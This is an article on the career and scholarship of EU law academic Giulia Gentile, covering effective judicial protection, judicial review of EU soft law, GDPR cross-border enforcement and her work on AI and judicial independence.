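# Giulia Gentile: career and work on EU law, courts and artificial intelligence

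## Education, academic posts and affiliations

Giulia Gentile is an Italian scholar of European Union (EU) law who teaches at Essex Law School in England. Her best-known work concerns effective judicial protection, the principle that anyone with a right under EU law must be able to enforce it before an independent court. In the early 2020s she began to extend this work to digital technology. She has written on how the EU enforces its data protection law, what online platforms owe their users, and whether judges who rely on artificial intelligence (AI) can still be independent.

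The EU has few courts of its own, so most people who rely on EU law do so before an ordinary national judge, who must apply EU rules and set aside national law that conflicts with them. A judge who is unsure what an EU rule means can ask the Court of Justice in Luxembourg, the EU's highest court, which answers the question and sends the case back. The Court of Justice can also declare acts of the EU institutions invalid. The Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union (the EU Charter) has been legally binding since December 2009. It applies to the EU institutions, and to member states when they implement EU law. Article 47 gives people whose EU rights have been violated the right to an effective remedy and a fair hearing before an independent tribunal. Much of Gentile's writing centres on that article.

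### Naples, Paris and London

Gentile comes from Naples and graduated in law from the University of Naples Federico II in 2014. In LSE Law School's *Welcome* (2021), an interview for a series on new staff at the London School of Economics (LSE), she traced her interest in EU law to an Erasmus exchange semester at the University Paris V in 2012. She was studying EU financial law and was struck by how deeply EU rules reached into national legal systems and the protection of individual rights. EU financial supervisors do much of their work through guidelines and recommendations, which lawyers call soft law because they influence conduct without being formally binding. Soft law later became one of her main topics.

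From Naples she went to King's College London for a master's degree in law (LLM), which she finished in 2016. There she took up data protection and EU regulation of the digital environment more generally. The EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its main law on personal data, in April of that year. But her doctorate, also at King's, was about the competing meanings of "effectiveness" in EU law, and her early journal articles dealt with courts and remedies. Her University of Essex staff profile, *Dr Giulia Gentile*, lists no journal article on a digital subject before 2022.

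While writing her thesis, Gentile taught at King's as a visiting lecturer and held research scholarships from its Centre of European Law and from the Max Planck Institute in Luxembourg that specialises in European procedural law. She was also a visiting scholar at the University Panthéon-Assas in Paris. In 2019 she and Takis Tridimas, a professor at King's, published an article on whether the "essence" of a fundamental right, the core that no law may touch, marks a reliable boundary. That year she and Luigi Lonardo also published a quantitative study of appeals to the Court of Justice over EU sanctions. Quantitative work was less common among EU lawyers than interpreting cases, and she later returned to questions of method.

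King's awarded Gentile her PhD in 2021, and the European Public Law Organization gave the thesis its prize the same year. According to the organization's *Thesis Prize*, the award dates from 1994 and goes each year to the best doctoral or postdoctoral thesis in public law with a European dimension. A committee of the European Group of Public Law, the organization's scientific council, chooses the winner, who may publish an article based on the thesis in the *European Review of Public Law*. Gentile published hers in 2022 as "One, No one, One Hundred Thousand: The Multi-faceted Effectiveness of EU Law", borrowing the title from a Pirandello novel. The University of Essex lists her book, *Principles of Effectiveness in EU Law*, as a 2027 title from Hart Publishing. She told LSE in October 2021 that she was finishing a proposal for it.

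### Legal practice, the Court of Justice and Maastricht

Gentile also trained as a lawyer in the Milan office of Clifford Chance, a large London-based firm, where she worked in mergers and acquisitions. She qualified at the Italian bar. By 2022 she was a non-practising member, according to the biography in *AI-driven justice and judicial independence*, the European University Institute's notice for a seminar she gave that July.

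Mergers have had little influence on Gentile's research, but her time in Luxembourg has had more. She worked there at the Court of Justice in the chambers of Judge Lucia Serena Rossi, as one of the small group of lawyers who help a judge with research and drafting. She told LSE Law School that she had contributed there to "the shaping and application of EU law", and to data protection law in particular. She had become interested in the subject as a master's student, and she worked on it in practice before producing a series of publications about it. She has not made the dates of this job public, but it fell between October 2018, when Rossi became a judge, and October 2021, when Gentile spoke of the work as past.

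Gentile also taught and did research at Maastricht University in the Netherlands before joining LSE, but none of her public biographies gives the years. Her job title there is "Teaching Fellow and Postdoctoral Researcher" in her Essex biography, but was "Lecturer and Postdoctoral Researcher" in her European University Institute one.

Two scholars at Maastricht became Gentile's regular collaborators. Mariolina Eliantonio, professor of European and comparative administrative law, co-edited a 2021 volume on EU soft law in the member states, to which Gentile contributed the chapter on France and the United Kingdom. Matteo Bonelli, then an assistant professor of EU law, wrote with her about a 2021 judgment of the Court of Justice in a case from Italy. The three later edited a two-volume work on Article 47.

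In the LSE interview, Gentile said she was proudest of an article that also dates from before her move to LSE. It appeared in the *European Constitutional Law Review* in November 2020 and argued that the EU courts should examine soft law more thoroughly. A few months later, in *Balgarska Narodna Banka*, the Court of Justice reviewed an EU recommendation in depth and declared it invalid. Gentile said the Court had "embraced the line of argument" in her paper, and that this showed academics can help to shape the law. The timing is consistent with her account, but the Court's judgments do not normally cite academic writing, so the text does not show whether the judges had her article in mind or reached the same view on their own. There is firmer evidence that she has influenced the Advocates General, who give the Court an independent opinion before it decides a case. Essex reports that they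 have cited her work.

### LSE and Florence

Gentile joined LSE Law School as a Fellow, an early-career post, in autumn 2021. She arrived with three book projects. Two were the Article 47 volumes, published in 2022 and 2023. The first, with an *Introduction* by Bonelli, Eliantonio and Gentile, covers the Court of Justice, and the second covers the national courts. The third project, a book based on her thesis, is forthcoming.

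The other was a handbook on research methods, which she edited with Lonardo, Rossana Deplano and Tobias Nowak and which Edward Elgar published in 2024. It argues that lawyers who study the EU should borrow from other disciplines. Her own chapter, with Monika Glavina and Nowak, applies this approach to national judges, according to a University of Essex (2024) interview about the book. That is a sensible choice, because if most EU law reaches people through national judges, how those judges use it matters a great deal, and researchers cannot learn this by reading the judgments of the Court of Justice.

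Gentile also published research on digital regulation while at LSE. In 2021, she sent evidence on the subject to a House of Lords committee with Martin Husovec and Andrew Murray. In 2022, she and Orla Lynskey wrote an article on how national authorities enforce the GDPR across borders. She also continued her earlier work on remedies, which shared with her data research a focus on enforcement. In *Effective judicial protection*, published in December 2022 while she was still at LSE, Gentile (2022) treated the right to a remedy as an essential part of how the EU enforces its own law.

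From 22 May to the end of July 2022, Gentile was a visiting scholar at the European University Institute in Florence, a postgraduate and research university set up by EU member states. CIVICA, an alliance of European universities that includes LSE and the Institute, paid for the visit under a scheme that lets postdoctoral researchers spend up to three months at a partner institution. Her project was on AI and judicial independence, the subject of an essay she published the same year. She told interviewers that the Court of Justice had already held that a country whose courts are not independent cannot guarantee EU rights. Courts were starting to use AI to support decisions or allocate cases among judges, but nobody had worked out how that principle applied to these uses. She thought the moment was right because EU recovery money was paying to digitise national courts.

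Deirdre Curtin, a law professor and the Institute's dean of graduate studies, supervised the visit and included Gentile in her events and panels. Urška Šadl, another law professor there, helped her join working groups on EU law and on the public digital sphere. On 14 July Gentile presented the project at a seminar whose programme included the question of how much governments and parliaments shape the courts when they decide which AI systems judges will use. Gentile also wrote the chapter on research methods in a 2026 Cambridge University Press volume on empirical legal studies in EU law, which Šadl co-edited.

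### Essex

Gentile moved to Essex Law School in 2023. In the same year she gained fellowship of the Higher Education Academy, a British recognition for university teachers. She has coordinated the school's Law and Technology research cluster since January 2024 and has been the university's co-lead for partnerships since September 2025. She teaches an introductory course in legal skills and Digital Technologies, Law and Society. She is also a co-principal investigator of EXPRESS2, an EU-funded project that runs from 2024 to 2027, and leads its work on digitisation.

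The University of Essex still listed Gentile as Lecturer in September 2026, although its *EXPRESS2 Coffee Forum*, the programme for an online event on 13 March 2026, had introduced her as Assistant Professor of Law. Evidence that she and three colleagues gave to a parliamentary inquiry on human rights and AI in 2026 also lists her as Lecturer. The two titles probably refer to the same post, since lecturer is the traditional British name for the first grade of a standard academic career and assistant professor is the usual international name for much the same grade.

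That inquiry is one of several she has advised. At Essex she has submitted evidence with Lorna Woods. She has also submitted evidence with Theodore Konstadinides and others on the act that governs what remains of EU law in the United Kingdom after Brexit. For the European Commission she worked on two studies in 2023, one about electronic voting and the other about how citizens with disabilities take part in elections. Neither is close to her main research, but both concern a question familiar from it, whether people can use in practice a right they hold on paper. She has also been a project assistant on a European Law Institute project to formulate fundamental constitutional principles and give guidance on applying them.

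Gentile has been a visiting professor at Unitelma Sapienza, an online university in Rome, since 25 August 2025. The university has a Department of Law and Digital Society, which suits her subject, but Essex does not specify which department is hosting her.

### DICOPO and the Centre for AI and Digital Humanism

Gentile holds roles in two organisations outside the universities. One is Digital Constitutionalism and Policy (DICOPO), a Brussels-based non-profit under Belgian law, where she is Research Co-Director on AI. It is named after digital constitutionalism, the school of thought that applies constitutional limits and rights to power exercised through digital technology, including by private companies. In *Fighting Disinformation and Regulatory Conundrums*, the draft programme for DICOPO's launch on 25 October 2023, the founders described a group of scholars, policymakers and business experts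 who would study how rights and powers are changing and recommend policy. Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the European Commission, was to give the keynote.

DICOPO's president is Oreste Pollicino, a professor of constitutional law at Bocconi University in Milan. The Commission appointed him "honest broker" for the drafting of the EU's 2022 code of practice on disinformation, according to Bocconi University's *Oreste Pollicino*. He told Ripamonti, in *Oreste Pollicino Appointed President of DICOPO*, that the group wanted to offer ideas to the next Commission "without lobbying for influence". I would not separate the two so sharply, since an organisation that offers the Commission ideas about digital policy presumably hopes to have some influence on it. The academic independence of its researchers, if anything, distinguishes it from a lobby.

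Gentile's publications show her link with the group more clearly than her job title, which Essex lists without describing the duties. In 2023 she reviewed Pollicino's book on the judicial protection of fundamental rights online, and she has since written with him on American AI policy and on digitisation and the separation of powers. She and Giovanni De Gregorio, another of the founders, warned in a 2023 piece that the digitisation of justice may blur the line between public and private actors. Pollicino and De Gregorio are two of the three editors of *The Oxford Handbook of Digital Constitutionalism*, to which she contributed a chapter on AI and judicial power in 2026.

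She also sits on the Scientific Council of the Centre for AI and Digital Humanism, or Digihumanism. Its executive director is Karine Caunes, the editor-in-chief of the *European Law Journal*. According to a speaker profile from CPDP, a conference on privacy and data protection, Caunes oversees international initiatives there that promote a democratic approach to AI governance based on individual rights.

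## Making EU rights enforceable in court

National courts hear most claims based on EU law, and they follow national procedure. Each country sets its own deadlines, fees and rules about who may sue, and a strict enough rule can make an EU right impossible to enforce. Since the 1970s the Court of Justice has limited how far these rules may restrict EU claims. It has relied on two ideas, effectiveness and effective judicial protection, and much of Gentile's work concerns the difference between them.

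### Effectiveness and effective judicial protection

Effectiveness of EU law means that EU rules must produce their intended results in the member states. Its best-known form is a test for national procedural rules that goes back to the 1976 *Rewe* judgment. Under this test, a national rule must not make it practically impossible or excessively difficult to enforce an EU right. Under a related test, equivalence, national courts must not treat EU claims worse than similar domestic ones.

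Effective judicial protection focuses on the person who relies on the right. The Court of Justice recognised this principle in *Johnston* (1986), in which a police officer in Northern Ireland complained of sex discrimination. Under British rules, a minister's certificate settled the matter and prevented judges from examining it. The Court held that national courts had to disregard those rules because she had a right to have a judge examine her claim.

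In her 2022 article on judicial protection, Gentile argued that the principle of effectiveness gives claimants no new rights and only tests whether the procedure for enforcing their existing ones is good enough. By contrast, effective judicial protection, which she called "the right to have EU rights", is a fundamental right with guarantees of its own, such as access to a court, equal treatment of the two sides and proportionate court fees.

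Effectiveness and effective judicial protection usually lead to the same result, since a person who sues over an EU right also helps to enforce EU law. Gentile's example of how they could conflict is the European Arrest Warrant, with which one member state asks another to arrest and hand over a suspect. If a country's procedural rules make it hard to prosecute people named in these warrants, effectiveness counts against the rules, but the suspects benefit from them. If someone could challenge the rules by invoking effective judicial protection, a right meant to protect individuals would be used against the suspects.

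She raised this as an open question because the Court of Justice had begun in 2018 to use the principle more broadly. The Court used it above all to make governments keep their courts independent, even where nobody was claiming a particular EU right. Gentile did not object to that aim, but she thought the Court had left it unclear whose interests the principle now serves.

Scholars disagree about how separate effective judicial protection is from the *Rewe* test. Sacha Prechal and Rob Widdershoven see it as partly a stronger version of that test. Gentile sides with Anthony Arnull, who thinks it has value of its own because the Court has used it to create new remedies. Her main example is *Francovich* (1991), which let people claim damages from a state that breaches EU law. I think the case is less clear than she suggests, because the Court justified the new remedy by both the full effectiveness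 of EU rules and the protection of individual rights.

Effectiveness also has several meanings, which Gentile examined in her doctoral thesis, *Multi-faceted effectiveness*. Her 2022 article takes its title from a Pirandello novel about a man who discovers that everyone he knows has a different idea of who he is. The Court uses the word for the *Rewe* test, for reading an unclear EU rule in the way that best achieves its purpose, and for requiring national courts to give remedies that their own law does not provide. Meyer, in *Functions and Constitutional Dimensions of Effectiveness*, likewise found that the principle has no single legal foundation or purpose. The differences matter to a national judge, who has to know whether a procedural rule fails only when it makes a claim nearly impossible, or as soon as it makes EU law work less well.

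Gentile's forthcoming book is titled *Principles of Effectiveness in EU Law: Shaping EU Judicial Federalism*. She uses "judicial federalism" to mean the way EU courts and national courts share the work of enforcing EU law. Effective judicial protection helps determine how they divide this work. Individuals can rarely sue in the EU courts directly, so national courts have to supply the remedies. Gentile (2024) drew on American scholarship to analyse judicial federalism in *EU Judicial Federalism*. Zglinski (2023) also uses the term in *The new judicial federalism*, which describes an increasingly hierarchical relationship between EU and national courts, with closer EU supervision of national procedures and court structures.

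### Article 47 and the "essence" of a right

Article 47 of the EU Charter codifies effective judicial protection. It guarantees an effective remedy and a fair and public hearing within a reasonable time before an independent and impartial tribunal previously established by law. It also lets people have a lawyer, and provides legal aid to those who cannot afford one where they need it for effective access to justice.

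The Court of Justice held in *Egenberger* (2018) that people can rely on Article 47 directly, without further legislation. The older, unwritten principle still exists alongside it. Article 19 of the Treaty on European Union separately obliges member states to provide sufficient remedies in the fields EU law covers. It reaches further than the EU Charter because it applies to any national court that might have to rule on EU law.

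Bonelli and colleagues began their two volumes by observing that the Court of Justice uses Article 47 more than any other provision of the EU Charter. The first volume compared the article's use across policy fields and found it uneven. Article 47 has played a key role in competition law since the Charter became binding, but its influence in tax law has grown more slowly. Roberto Caranta argued that the Court does not yet take adequate account of the article in public procurement, and Ludwig Krämer argued that the Court should rethink its approach to environmental cases. The Treaties give the Court little jurisdiction in foreign policy, and Sara Poli showed that the Court had used the article to extend that jurisdiction. In *Conclusions*, the closing chapter, Bonelli, Eliantonio and Gentile called the use of Article 47 remarkable in both quantity and quality.

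The contributors to the second volume, on national courts, worked from a questionnaire. According to the IACL-AIDC Blog's *Article 47 of the EU Charter and Effective Judicial Protection, Volume 2* (2023), the aim was to see how far courts in different countries agree. In most of these countries, Article 47 is again the Charter provision that judges use most, even when they decide a case without consulting the Court of Justice.

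That is useful to know because most cases never reach the Court of Justice in Luxembourg, but it does not show that claimants win or that remedies have improved. Article 47 would probably come up often anyway, since almost anyone in a lawsuit can complain about procedure, whatever the dispute. The editors also mention legal scholar Eleni Frantziou's concern that Article 47's popularity might obscure other Charter rights.

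Laws may limit the right in Article 47, but they must respect its essence. In *Schrems I* (2015), the Court of Justice found a breach of that essence because people had no legal remedy in the United States to protect their personal data. It has since held that judicial independence is also part of the essence. *The Essence of the Fundamental Right to an Effective Remedy* (Gutman, 2019) examines how the Court has developed this idea.

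The doubt in the title of Tridimas and Gentile's 2019 article, "The Essence of Rights: An Unreliable Boundary?", is reasonable, because a court that declares one part of a right untouchable has to rank the parts, and the EU Charter does not explain how. Yet Gentile relied on this boundary herself in 2022. She distinguished effective judicial protection from effectiveness partly because a law may restrict that protection but never remove its core. Her argument is somewhat weaker if courts cannot reliably identify the core.

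### The argument about soft law

In *Ensuring Effective Judicial Review of EU Soft Law* (2020), Gentile turned from national procedure to the EU institutions. She started from the claim that texts without binding force still affect people. The institutions favour recommendations, guidelines and public statements because these are quick to issue and need little public debate. Such texts can be used even in areas where the EU has no power to legislate. Gentile counted 138 opinions and recommendations between January 2019 and early June 2020. One of her examples of a statement with serious consequences was a March 2013 statement by the Eurogroup, the finance ministers of the euro area, on financial assistance to Cyprus. Cyprus then made investors and depositors bear part of the cost of rescuing its banks.

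Next she turned to the action for annulment, which asks the EU courts directly to strike down an EU act. In *ERTA* (1971) the Court of Justice said it would review any measure intended to have legal effects, whatever its form. Gentile argued that later judgments had departed from this. The EU courts refused to review the Eurogroup's statement on Cyprus, largely because the Eurogroup has no power to take decisions. In *Belgium v Commission* (2018) the Court of Justice refused to review a recommendation on online gambling, because under the Treaties recommendations have no binding force. She thought this reasoning circular, since the form of a text then determines which effects the judges can find in it.

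If Gentile is right, institutions can influence governments, companies and individuals through texts that nobody can challenge directly. She proposed that the Court read the Treaties in the spirit of liberal constitutionalism, the view that judges should interpret a constitution flexibly to limit public power and protect individual rights. The Court had done so in *Les Verts* (1986), when it reviewed an act of the European Parliament although the Treaty did not then list the Parliament's acts as open to review. She argued that it should likewise look at what soft law does in practice and allow annulment actions where a text has legal effects on third parties.

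The wording of the Treaties is a serious obstacle, because Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union expressly excludes recommendations and opinions from annulment actions. Arnull (2018), in *EU Recommendations and Judicial Review*, called Belgium's lawsuit "a bold step". Gentile acknowledged the exclusion but argued that it does not mention guidelines, statements or press releases, and that the judges themselves created the strict notion of "legally binding effects". I find this convincing for guidelines. For recommendations, however, she was asking the Court to override an explicit exception in the Treaty, which it did not have to do in *Les Verts*.

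She also relied on *UPA* (2002). Selanec (2025) quotes the passage in which the Court said that individuals are "entitled to effective judicial protection" of their rights under EU law. But in the same judgment the Court refused to relax the rules on who may bring an annulment action, and left any reform to the member states. Those rules would also limit the benefit of her proposal. Private applicants generally have to show that an act concerns them directly and individually, while governments do not, so allowing annulment actions against soft law would at first help governments more than the individuals she wanted to protect.

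Gentile also considered practical objections, such as the risk of a flood of cases in the EU courts. She cited research that had found no such flood in countries with looser rules. According to a research note by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), courts in eight member states sometimes hear challenges to soft law that resembles a binding administrative measure. That suggests such review is workable, although the EU has only two courts to handle the cases, while a country can spread them over many.

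Another objection is that lawsuits would slow the EU down in an emergency such as the COVID-19 pandemic, when it issued a great deal of soft law. She answered that emergency measures must also respect the rule of law, and that courts matter more where there has been little democratic debate. Her answer does not address the risk that the Commission will publish less guidance if it expects to be taken to court over it. People would then know less about how officials mean to apply the law.

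People can already challenge soft law indirectly by disputing it in a national court, which may then ask the Court of Justice whether the text is valid. Gentile argued that the answer often comes too late. An annulment action must begin within about two months, before a text has had much effect, but a question from a national court may arrive years later, when regulators and companies have adapted to the text. In her 2022 article she added that national judges are often reluctant to ask. These are real weaknesses of the indirect route, but the short deadline for annulment actions shuts out people whom a guideline affects only later.

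### The two judgments of 2021

Both of the cases that followed reached the Court of Justice from national courts, and both concerned the European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency that guides national bank supervisors. Gentile (2021) analysed them in *To be or not to be (legally binding)?*

*BT v Balgarska Narodna Banka*, decided in March 2021, arose from a depositor's claim for damages against the Bulgarian central bank. An EBA recommendation had found that the central bank failed to declare in time that deposits at a troubled bank were unavailable. The Court of Justice held that the recommendation was not binding, but that national courts had to take it into account and that people harmed by the breach must be able to rely on it when they claim damages. The Court then carried out the first in-depth review of an EU recommendation and declared it invalid, so the depositor lost a document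 that supported the claim. It was invalid because the EBA had inferred from other acts of the central bank that the deposits were unavailable, whereas an earlier judgment required an explicit decision.

In *Fédération bancaire française*, decided that July, a French banking federation challenged EBA guidelines on how banks design and sell their products. The Court of Justice held that the EBA had only a power "to exhort and to persuade", so the guidelines were not open to an annulment action, but a national court could still ask whether they were valid. Godfrey (2024) notes that the Court described its standard of review in such cases as "stringent". The Court still upheld the guidelines, against the advice of Advocate General Michal Bobek that they went beyond the EBA's powers.

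| | *BT v Balgarska Narodna Banka* | *Fédération bancaire française* |
|---|---|---|
| EBA text | Recommendation | Guidelines |
| Binding? | No | No |
| How it reached the Court | Question from a national court | Question from a national court |
| Result | Invalid | Valid |

The Court therefore confirmed that it can strike down soft law, but it refused to allow the route that Gentile had argued for. She said in the LSE interview that the Court had embraced her argument, but this was true only of her general point that soft law needs closer scrutiny. The July judgment had rejected her main proposal before the interview.

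Her analysis of the two cases is much more critical than the interview. She called it "far-fetched" to deny that such texts have binding effects. Once a national supervisor accepts EBA guidelines, banks have little choice but to follow them, and a supervisor that rejects them must explain why. She also asked what it means to declare a text invalid if it never bound anyone. Bobek had similarly said that a court that annuls an act without any legal effects is "killing something that was always dead". *Judicial review of EU soft law acts*, an article by other scholars, also describes the current system of review as insufficient.

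Neither judgment cites Gentile, but the Court does not normally cite academics, so the dates are better evidence of whether she influenced it. Her article appeared online on 2 November 2020. Advocate General Manuel Campos Sánchez-Bordona had already proposed in September that the Court review the Bulgarian recommendation and declare it invalid, and the Court's judgment took a similar approach. The judges may have read her article before they decided, but they did not need it to reach this result.

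The University of Essex says that the Slovenian Constitutional Court and the EBA, as well as the Advocates General, have cited her work, but it does not identify the cases or documents.

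## Data protection, online platforms and digital regulation

Under the GDPR, anyone can complain free of charge to a national data protection authority, which must then look into the complaint. This is simple when the company is in the same country, but when its main office is elsewhere in the EU, several authorities share the case and the person who complained can easily be left out. Gentile examined this procedure in *Deficient by Design?* (2022), written with Orla Lynskey, a specialist in data protection law who was then her colleague at LSE. The article argued that the procedure's failures came from its design, and not only from the Irish authority, which oversees many of the largest technology companies and which critics often blamed.

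### From Vienna to Dublin

Take an invented case. A woman in Vienna complains that a social media company uses her personal data for advertising without valid consent. The company's main EU office is in Dublin. Her complaint then goes through these steps:

1. She complains to the Austrian authority, because she lives in Austria. She could also have chosen the authority where she works or where the alleged breach took place.
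2. The Austrian authority informs the Irish one, which becomes the "lead" authority because the company has its main office in Ireland. Lawyers call this arrangement the one-stop shop, since the company deals with only one authority.
3. The Irish authority investigates under Irish procedural law and sends a draft decision to the other authorities with a stake in the case, including the Austrian one.
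4. Those authorities may object. If the Irish authority rejects an objection, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board, an EU body that brings the national authorities together. The Board settles it with a binding decision.
5. If the complaint succeeds, the Irish authority adopts the final decision against the company. If it fails, the Austrian authority adopts the decision, so that the woman can challenge it in an Austrian court.

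Before the GDPR, several authorities could investigate the same company at once, each under its own rules, and companies could look for the country that treated them best. Lawmakers hoped the one-stop shop would end both practices. In return, the stricter authorities gave up some of their power to act alone.

### Where the procedure fails complainants

The woman has little say once her complaint reaches Dublin. Irish law determines her status in the case, and the GDPR entitles her to little beyond information about the complaint's progress and outcome. She has no guaranteed chance to answer the company's evidence, although the case concerns her fundamental rights. The GDPR also gives her no right to be heard by the Board.

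Going to court is harder still, because anyone who sues a data protection authority must do so in that authority's country. If the Austrian authority rejects her complaint, she can sue at home, but the real reasoning may be in a separate decision that the Irish authority sent to the company. If the Irish authority does nothing, or upholds her complaint but takes only weak measures, she has to sue in Ireland. To challenge the Board in the EU courts, she would normally have to show that its decision concerns her directly and individually, as private applicants must when they challenge soft law. Gentile and Lynskey concluded that these arrangements do not provide the effective remedy that Article 47 requires.

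The lead authority also settles much of the case before the other authorities can object. It might investigate only whether a company's privacy notice was clear, not whether the company had valid consent. The Irish authority similarly limited its Twitter inquiry to how the company had reported a data breach. Other authorities thought Twitter had also broken rules on security and accountability, but the Board could not decide this because the inquiry had not gathered enough material. The German side suggested a fine of €7.3 million to €22 million, and the Irish authority imposed €450,000. In the next dispute, about WhatsApp, the Board was more assertive and the fine rose fourfold.

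The Twitter case is good evidence of the lead authority's power, but weaker evidence of how complainants fare, because the Irish authority opened the inquiry on its own initiative.

Differences between national procedures cause further delay. Non-profit organisations may complain on someone's behalf, but the Irish authority reportedly asked some of them for more information after the authorities in Norway and the Czech Republic had already accepted their complaints. Authorities also disagree about whether every complaint must end in a decision. Some settle complaints informally or turn them into inquiries of their own. Informal settlement saves time and may satisfy the complainant, but it also lets a company that repeatedly breaks the rules avoid a finding against it. Without such a finding, the complainant will struggle to claim damages.

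Some authorities have found ways around the one-stop shop. The French authority fined Google under the EU's separate electronic privacy rules, which the one-stop shop does not cover, and France's highest administrative court upheld the decision. Gentile and Lynskey saw such workarounds as a sign that authorities no longer trusted the common procedure. They also saw a threat to the rule of law, because people and companies in different countries were not treated equally under the same regulation.

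It is hard to tell how much worse Ireland performs than other countries. An Irish parliamentary report compared 4 decisions in the 196 cases where Ireland was the lead authority with 852 decisions in Austria and 700 in Spain, but the Austrian and Spanish figures appear to cover decisions of every kind. The article warned that reliable data for such comparisons did not exist.

### What the article proposed

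Gentile and Lynskey wrote that many of the shortcomings came from how the authorities and the Board applied the rules. Despite their title, they did not mainly blame the design, so they looked first for remedies that needed no new legislation. EU law already obliges the authorities to cooperate sincerely. The Board could insist on further investigation when a lead authority has defined a case too narrowly, even if that means restarting the procedure. The Commission could take a member state to court if its authority kept obstructing the others. The Court of Justice could recognise a principle of equality between authorities and explain how far the rights to good administration and to an effective remedy bind them.

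These proposals are less convincing than the diagnosis. Gentile and Lynskey conceded that appeals for cooperation had "fallen on deaf ears" and doubted whether a legal duty would work any better. A Commission lawsuit would be slow and awkward, because it would hold a government responsible for an authority that EU law requires to be independent of that government. They also suggested that GDPR fines are severe enough to count as criminal penalties under the European Convention on Human Rights, so that authorities would have to meet stricter standards of fairness. But those standards protect the accused, in this case the company, and would do little for the woman in Vienna.

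Gentile and Lynskey treated new legislation as a last resort and wanted any common procedural rules to let complainants participate effectively. They were wary of handing cross-border complaints to the Board, since member states might resist, industry might find a single enforcer easier to capture, and complainants would lose an authority close to home. Brito Bastos and Pałka (2023) proposed centralisation in *Is Centralised General Data Protection Regulation Enforcement a Constitutional Necessity?*, and distinguished regular cross-border cases from cases of common European concern. This distinction partly addresses the concern about distance, because ordinary complaints could stay with national authorities.

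### Does the 2025 regulation answer the criticism?

The Commission proposed legislation in July 2023, nine months after the article appeared. The proposal led to a regulation of the European Parliament and Council *laying down additional procedural rules on the enforcement of Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2025). The EU adopted it on 26 November 2025, according to Pingen's *New Regulation Speeds Up Handling of Cross-Border GDPR Complaints* (2026). Its effects are still unknown because it applies from 2 April 2027, and its main rules will not cover complaints lodged before then.

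On paper, the woman in Vienna would be better off. Once the Austrian authority had found her complaint admissible, the Irish authority could not reopen that question. In all but simple cases, the Irish authority would have to tell the others early on what it planned to investigate. If they could not agree on the scope, it would have to ask the Board for a binding decision. Before any finding against the company, she would receive the preliminary findings, without confidential material, and could comment in writing. She could also comment before her complaint was rejected. If the Board's decision might lead to a rejection, the Board would have to hear her on any new points. Every complaint must end in a decision that someone can challenge in court.

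The regulation also sets deadlines for the main steps:

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Authority that received the complaint passes it on | 6 weeks from receipt |
| Lead authority sends the others a summary of key issues | 3 months after it confirms that it is competent |
| Other authorities comment on the summary | 4 weeks, or 6 if the lead authority extends the period |
| Complainant comments on the preliminary findings | 3 to 6 weeks, as the lead authority decides |
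| Lead authority submits a draft decision | 15 months after it confirms that it is competent, plus up to 12 in exceptional cases |

A decision that misses these deadlines remains valid, although a court must consider the delay when it decides whether an authority has failed to handle a complaint. A complex case may take 27 months just to reach a draft decision, and objections and a dispute before the Board may follow.

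The largest remaining gap is that the regulation creates no new judicial remedies. If the Irish authority did nothing, the woman would still have to sue it in Ireland, which few people will do over a privacy complaint.

The new rules would not have settled the Twitter dispute early either. A lead authority must take a disagreement about scope to the Board only if the investigation began with a complaint. In an inquiry it opened itself, it must hear the other authorities' comments on the scope but may then carry on as planned. The other authorities will at least see more of the evidence through a shared electronic case file, and they can base their objections on it. The European Parliament's *Further specifying procedural rules* traces this file to Parliament's negotiating position.

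Privacy groups were much harsher about the reform. During the negotiations, noyb, the organisation founded by the campaigner Max Schrems, warned in *EU pledged to improve GDPR cooperation* that procedures would become slower and more complex. In *A missed opportunity for enforcement* (2025), EDRi acknowledged some improvements in the final text but feared that it would entrench old problems. The groups may prove right about speed, since every new chance to comment takes time. But the regulation guarantees complainants a voice, which Gentile and Lynskey had considered critical.

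### The "Rejoinder"

Lynskey became more sceptical of the GDPR itself. In 2023 she argued that data protection law cannot be both complete and effective, because it covers almost everything people do with personal data and no authority can enforce that much law. Gentile replied to this and other criticisms in a 2025 book chapter subtitled "A Rejoinder".

In *The (In)Effectiveness of EU Data Protection*, Gentile sorted criticisms of EU data protection law into three groups. Some critics say the law is too broad to enforce. Others say the Court of Justice gives data protection too much weight against rights such as freedom of expression, and that the EU exports its balance between these rights to the rest of the world. A third group thinks the law protects people too little, because it leaves technology companies' business model intact and adds paperwork, such as risk assessments that companies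 can treat as a formality. She noted that this last criticism partly contradicts the others.

She answered that the criticisms mirror a wider backlash against human rights, which critics also call too broad, too expensive and too easy for private companies to use for their own ends. She accepted that many of the criticisms have merit, but wanted lawmakers to filter out those that amount to hostility towards rights in general. She argued that data protection suits the digital world because it protects people against powerful organisations, sets up a dialogue about how to apply the rules, and extends across borders. She borrowed the legal scholar Gráinne de Búrca's idea that human rights work through repeated engagement between the parties, so early failures do not prove that a right is useless.

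The comparison with human rights is fair, but it does not refute the critics, because an authority with too few staff cannot deal with every complaint, whatever they think of human rights. The point about dialogue is also hard to reconcile with the 2022 article, in which Gentile and Lynskey called the exclusion of complainants "striking". Three years later, Gentile offered the GDPR's cross-border procedures as examples of dialogue, while saying that the people whose data are at stake take part "to a more limited extent".

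She argued more persuasively that a right can be valuable even if many people never use it, as with the right to vote or to take paid leave. But unlike most people who don't vote, someone whose complaint has been stuck in another country for years did not choose to go without the benefit of their right.

### Digital constitutionalism

In the chapter, digital constitutionalism means using law, especially public law, to restrain private companies that hold power in the digital world. Constitutions traditionally limit what governments may do. The argument for extending their principles to companies is that a few platforms now set the terms on which people speak, find information and do business.

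*Google Spain* (2014) is one of Gentile's examples. A Spanish man objected that a search for his name still led to old newspaper notices about the forced sale of his property over social security debts. The Court of Justice held that Google was responsible for how it processed personal data in its search results. People could therefore ask it to remove links that were inadequate, irrelevant or excessive, even links to lawfully published pages. The judgment limited Google's power in the name of fundamental rights, but the company now also had to weigh a person's privacy against the public's interest in finding the page.

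Gentile's work on due process under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, deals with the same difficulty. A platform that removes a user's post must give reasons, and all but the smallest platforms must offer a free internal complaint procedure. Users can also turn to a certified independent body, but its decisions do not bind the platform. These safeguards resemble a court's, except that the platform judges its own conduct in the internal procedure. Users can still sue, but *The Enforcement Dilemmas in Europe's Digital Rulebook*, published by Tech Policy Press, observes that the Act gives courts a less prominent role than the GDPR does.

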